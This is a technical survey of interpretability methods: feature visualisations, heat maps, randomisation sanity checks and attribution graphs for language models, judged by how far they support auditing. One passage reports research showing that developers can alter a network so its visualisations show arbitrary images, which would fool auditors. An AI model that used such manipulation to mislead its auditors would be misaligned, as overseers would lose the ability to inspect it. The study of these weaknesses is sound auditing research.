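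Compositional proofs already work for ordinary networks cut between layers, and for controllers that hand over at a known position and speed. There are good arguments, but little evidence so far, for using them on modules inside a network, with interfaces that people chose and contracts that trace back to requirements.

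## What visualisation methods have and have not been shown to reveal

A verifier can prove something about a network without showing how the network works. Visualisation methods, by contrast, give people a picture of one unit or one decision, but that picture guarantees nothing about other inputs.

Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly excites a chosen unit. A saliency map, or heat map, colours each part of an input by its apparent importance to the output. An attribution graph is a diagram of how strongly a network's internal parts influenced one another and the output for one input. People often infer more from these pictures than the method established, and they need a separate experiment to justify those extra conclusions.

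| Picture | What it shows | What readers often take it to show | Experiment that would justify this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | An input that excites one unit | What the unit detects in ordinary inputs | Use the picture to predict the unit's activation on new, ordinary inputs |
| Heat map | A score for each part of one input | Which parts the network relied on | Change those parts and compare the effect on the output with the scores |
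| Attribution graph | Estimated influences between parts on one input | The steps by which the network reached its output | Alter parts of the original network, in many combinations, and compare the effects with the graph |

A heat map scores inputs, not parameters, so even a perfect one would not provide causal traceability. The reliability of heat maps still matters because EASA mentions them as a way to explain vision systems.

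### Images that excite a unit

Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For a unit with activation a(x), a program looks for

x* = the input x that maximises a(x) − λ·R(x)

where R is a penalty on unnatural-looking images and λ sets its strength. The program starts from random noise, uses backpropagation to find how each pixel affects the activation, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. As Barez and colleagues recount, a series of articles from 2017 used such images to argue that networks contain features people can recognise, and the search for circuits grew out of this work.

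The method finds the input that activates a unit most, which may reveal little about how the unit responds to inputs that activate it less. In the XOR network, with inputs between 0 and 1, both hidden units are most active at (1,1), so the method produces the same picture for both. Yet at (1,0), h1 is at half its maximum and h2 is off.

Optimised images do help people to some extent. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski and colleagues showed participants either optimised images or example photographs that strongly excited part of a network. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it. They were right 82 per cent of the time with the optimised images and 92 per cent with the example photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Guessing would give 50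 per cent.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes the optimised images the same way as photographs. They made an optimised image for each class that the classifier Inception-V1 recognises. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations for that image were to the activations for photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

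The optimised images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, a photograph of a cat was no more similar to the "cat" image than to a photograph of a pizza. The mismatch might be harmless in the very first layers, which respond to edges and textures, but it extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The test covered only images made for the final layer of one network, so it doesn't settle how well the method works for units in the middle layers.

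Better optimisation would not remove the basic problem. Geirhos and colleagues considered an ideal case in which someone knows the inputs that excite a unit most and least, and the unit's activation for each. Without further knowledge, the safest prediction of its activation for any other input is halfway between the two. They proved that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the images can guarantee a better prediction.

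This is true even of two very simple units:

first unit = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2

second unit = 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2

If the inputs range from 0 to 1, both units have their lowest activation, 0, at (0,0) and their highest, 1, at (1,1). Their visualisations are therefore identical, but on (1,0) the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The theorem concerns guarantees, and the images may work better on typical trained units, as the 82 per cent suggests, but someone still has to check this for the unit in question.

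A developer can also make the images misleading. Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the images showed arbitrary patterns, such as the Mona Lisa. When they scrambled the images for the whole last layer of Inception-V1, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they gave all 512 units of a layer nearly identical images without changing the network's accuracy. They conclude that a regulator should not rely on feature visualisation to audit a network that someone else trained. They recommend using it to explore a network but not to confirm a claim, and always with real examples, although a developer can manipulate those too.

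For language models, researchers usually look at the passages of text on which a feature is most active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found that these examples can also mislead. They studied how an Anthropic model adds two numbers below 100, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 problems. They had labelled many features wrongly from the text examples alone. One seemed to represent "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. For a feature that seems to concern refusals or harmful requests, nobody can list all the cases and check the label this way.

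### Four heat maps for one decision

A heat map scores every pixel or word by its importance to one output. There are many ways to compute the scores, and they can disagree even on the XOR network. The table shows four of them on the input (1,1).

| Method | Score for an input x1 | Scores for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output with respect to x1 | −1, −1 |
| Gradient times input | x1 × slope | −1, −1 |
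| Integrated Gradients | (x1 − its baseline value) × average slope on the straight line from the baseline to the input | 0, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | Slope, but with negative slopes set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | 1, 1 |

A small increase in either input lowers the output by the same amount, so the gradient is −1. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline that represents the absence of input, here (0,0). Between (0,0) and (1,1), the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the slopes average zero. Guided backpropagation drops the contribution through h2 because the slope there is negative, and keeps the positive contribution through h1.

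The zeros are probably the most misleading scores in the table, because switching off either input would change the output from 0 to 1. They also depend on the baseline. If it were (1,0), x1 would still score 0 but x2 would score −1.

### Randomising the weights

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying the learned weights should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. A map that explains how pictures relate to labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

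Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser map. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training. The XOR network shows how a map can stay the same when weights change. If we change the output weight of h2 from −2 to −50, guided backpropagation still gives both inputs a score of 1.

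People could still make out the shape of a bird in Integrated Gradients maps after several blocks of the network had random weights. But the signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after randomisation dropped to zero almost immediately. The shape survives because the method multiplies each slope by the input's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is black, for example, the black background around a white digit scores zero whatever the weights are. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily mistake one from a network with random weights for a genuine explanation.

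Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise would do very well on the randomization test, because it changes completely every time. A good map should sometimes stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank even when the upper layers have random weights. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images in order of their supposed importance and measured how far the correct class's score fell. Guided backpropagation did better on this blurring test than the gradient methods that had beaten it on the randomization test.

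The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined several objects in each picture and let only one determine the label, which made it clear what a good map should highlight. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

By 2026, researchers still used the randomisation test as a minimum requirement, but no longer to rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and still lists guided backpropagation as failing. Results for new methods still vary. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised all of a network's weights and compared the regions highlighted in 100 photographs before and after. The overlap was only about 4 per cent of the total area highlighted. But in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a new method called SplitLRP gave almost the same map after the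 last three feed-forward layers of a classifier were randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Binder and colleagues' argument explains why a map might stay partly the same, but a map that barely changes is harder to explain.

Whether a map appears to pass a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a map built into the network had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after randomisation, which suggests failure, but the most important tenth of each map overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative scores nearly always have a high cosine similarity. For instance, (6, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 5, 6) score 0.99 although their peaks are at opposite ends.

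### What a score does not imply

A map that passes these tests depends on the weights, but its scores may still not mean what people think. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that researchers often consider desirable:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for the baseline.
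- Linearity: if a network only adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for inputs instead of weights. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that someone who has only such scores cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether it would have any effect. This is because, for any set of scores, there are networks that share them but behave in opposite ways near the input. The result applies to every class of models rich enough to include ordinary ReLU networks.

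The scores fail because they must account for everything the network does between the baseline and the input, while the user usually wants to know the effect of small changes near the input. The plain gradient is more reliable for very small changes. On (1,1), it correctly shows that raising either XOR input slightly would lower the output.

People draw practical conclusions from these scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival result. The theorem shows that the scores alone can't support this conclusion, though it may still be true. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on changed inputs. For the misread runway sign, an investigator could repaint the sign in the picture, remove the fog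 or cover the lettering, and see which change corrects the label.

Such experiments can also be used to evaluate a heat map. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and if the model was trained on inputs with such changes. The training matters because covering a sign with a grey patch also adds the patch to the image, and a network that was never trained on such patches may react to the patch itself.

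Some researchers instead check whether a map highlights the object named by the label. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) finds that maps from larger models do not reliably score better on this test. The test is weak for auditing because a network might recognise trucks by the road beneath them, in which case a faithful map should highlight the road and would score poorly.

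### How to build and prune an attribution graph

Attribution graphs look inside the network, so they come closer to causal traceability than heat maps. Ameisen and colleagues built them for a small research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. The largest had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.
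2. They run the original model on one prompt and hold its attention patterns and normalization fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
3. They calculate how much each active part contributes to each later one.
4. They remove the parts with the least influence on the output.
5. They group similar features by hand and label the groups.

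The formula for step 3 is

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

where the weight covers all the direct routes from s to t. The edges into a feature add up to the total it receives before its nonlinear function. If one source has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25, the edges are 1.5 and −0.5 and the total is 1.

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, a program ignores the signs of the edges and converts them into shares of the target's input, here 75 and 25 per cent. It then multiplies the shares along each path and adds the results. If a word supplies 40 per cent of the first source's input, its influence on the target through that path is 0.75 × 0.4, or 30 per cent. The default setting keeps the nodes that together have about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically removes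 nine out of ten nodes.

For a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how the size of the graph depends on the pruning threshold.

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes and error nodes counted as missing. It doesn't measure the share of the original model's computation that someone could explain, because it leaves out the fixed attention patterns.

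### How often the graphs work

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say in the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those cases they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Ameisen and colleagues measured accuracy in several ways. When the transcoder replaced all the MLP blocks of the research model, without error nodes, the resulting model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful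 but inexact guide to which connections matter. The match was reasonable one layer after a change but much worse over many layers.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar test to an image generator and finds its graphs about as accurate as earlier ones for a language model. But when the predicted effects were small or moderate, two connections with similar predictions could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects.

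The graphs failed most clearly on three kinds of prompt. The first was prompts where the important computation happened in attention. Haiku was asked in which of three years the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it was attending to option B, not how it determined that option B was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, which addresses part of this problem.

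The graphs also leave out features that are inactive because something suppressed them. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally on, but familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, an analyst has to know why those features were off, but the graph doesn't show them by default.

The third problem was unusual prompts. When someone asked Haiku for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its cause. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who will often be interested in such prompts.

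### Fourteen parts or 158

An attribution graph can look convincing and still omit most of what the model needs. Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of the subcomponents in their four-layer language model. In one example, the text is an opening angle bracket, "u", a comma and "v", and the model gives a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket.

They pruned the graph in two ways. The lenient version removed the subcomponents outside the graph. In the adversarial version, an optimizer could restore any amount of each one to do the most damage, and the graph still had to predict the bracket. They did the same for two sentences, one about a princess who lost "her" crown and one about a prince who lost "his" crown.

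| Next token | Probability in the full model | Parts after lenient pruning | Parts after adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing angle bracket | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |
| "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |

The graph with 14 parts predicts the bracket correctly under lenient ablation but fails completely under adversarial ablation. The six parts for "her" behave the same way. They give "her" a probability of 0.895 under lenient ablation, higher than in the full model, and below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

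The six parts are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. Those other parts are absent in a lenient test, so the test can't detect that the graph is missing the parts that suppress them in the full model.

The larger bracket graph is a second example of how lenient tests can mislead, in this case by making a part the model needs look unnecessary. Removing the graph's second-layer attention outputs from the full model at "v" reduced the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the graph reduced it to 0.021 under adversarial ablation but left it at about 1 under lenient ablation. Pruning similarly produced unfaithful circuits in weight-sparse models.

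Even the larger graphs are incomplete. Adversarial ablation still lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383, although the optimizer had only four steps. With 160 or more steps, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' tests of the whole decomposition, it might lower the probability much further. A graph of 150 parts is also a lot to read, and the team described the main pathways to "her" without trying to understand the whole graph.

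### Why a graph cannot compute the output

A graph can't work as a small copy of the network, however large it is, because an edge records only how strongly one part influenced another on one input, not the rule that connects them.

For the input (1,1), a graph of the XOR network would show that h2 receives 1 from each input and −1 from its bias, and that it contributes −2 to the output. The graph would not show the ReLU, which keeps h2 from falling below zero. Someone who used the same connections to work through (0,0) without the ReLU would get −1 for h2 and 2 for the output, but the network's actual output is 0.

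Bushnaq and colleagues test a graph by running the original network with some of its subcomponents removed. The graph specifies which subcomponents to keep, and the network computes the output. A full explanation would also include the rules for that computation, so that people could calculate the output from the explanation alone.

### From a picture to a tested claim

The researchers who make these visualisations mostly defend them as a source of hypotheses. An analyst facing millions of features has to choose which ones to test, and a graph can narrow the choice to a few dozen. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of changing them, so the results couldn't influence the labels.

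Their best-known example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model first works out "Texas" and then finds its capital. To test whether the answer depended on this intermediate step, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

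This is good evidence that the model uses a "Texas" step, because the graph predicted a specific new answer. It doesn't show that the step is the only route, and the graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The interventions were also fairly crude. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest, whereas the graph makes predictions about each feature and layer.

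Nobody has yet shown that one of these graphs is complete. For a graph to be complete, the parts outside it would have to stay irrelevant in any combination someone might realistically produce, and the bracket and pronoun graphs look convincing but fall far short of this. An incomplete graph can be enough for an auditor who wants to find a model's reason for an answer, but not for one who wants to rule out a hidden reason.

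There is also little evidence that a graph holds for inputs other than the one it came from. Some do carry over, such as the six parts for "her", which also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But only 95 of the 150 parts in the larger princess graph reappeared at the same positions in the prince graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku 12 prompts that all lead to the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all 12. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that features in early and late layers differ in how well they carry over when the names in a prompt change. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms they found operate beyond the examples they studied, but say they cannot guarantee it.

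A fair test would fix the explanation before choosing the inputs. Gao and colleagues did this when they correctly predicted from a circuit that their model would close long nested lists wrongly. For the runway-sign reader, an investigator would use the graph of the foggy-morning error to predict which other signs the network will misread, in weather and at airports not used to draw the graph, and then run the network on those signs.
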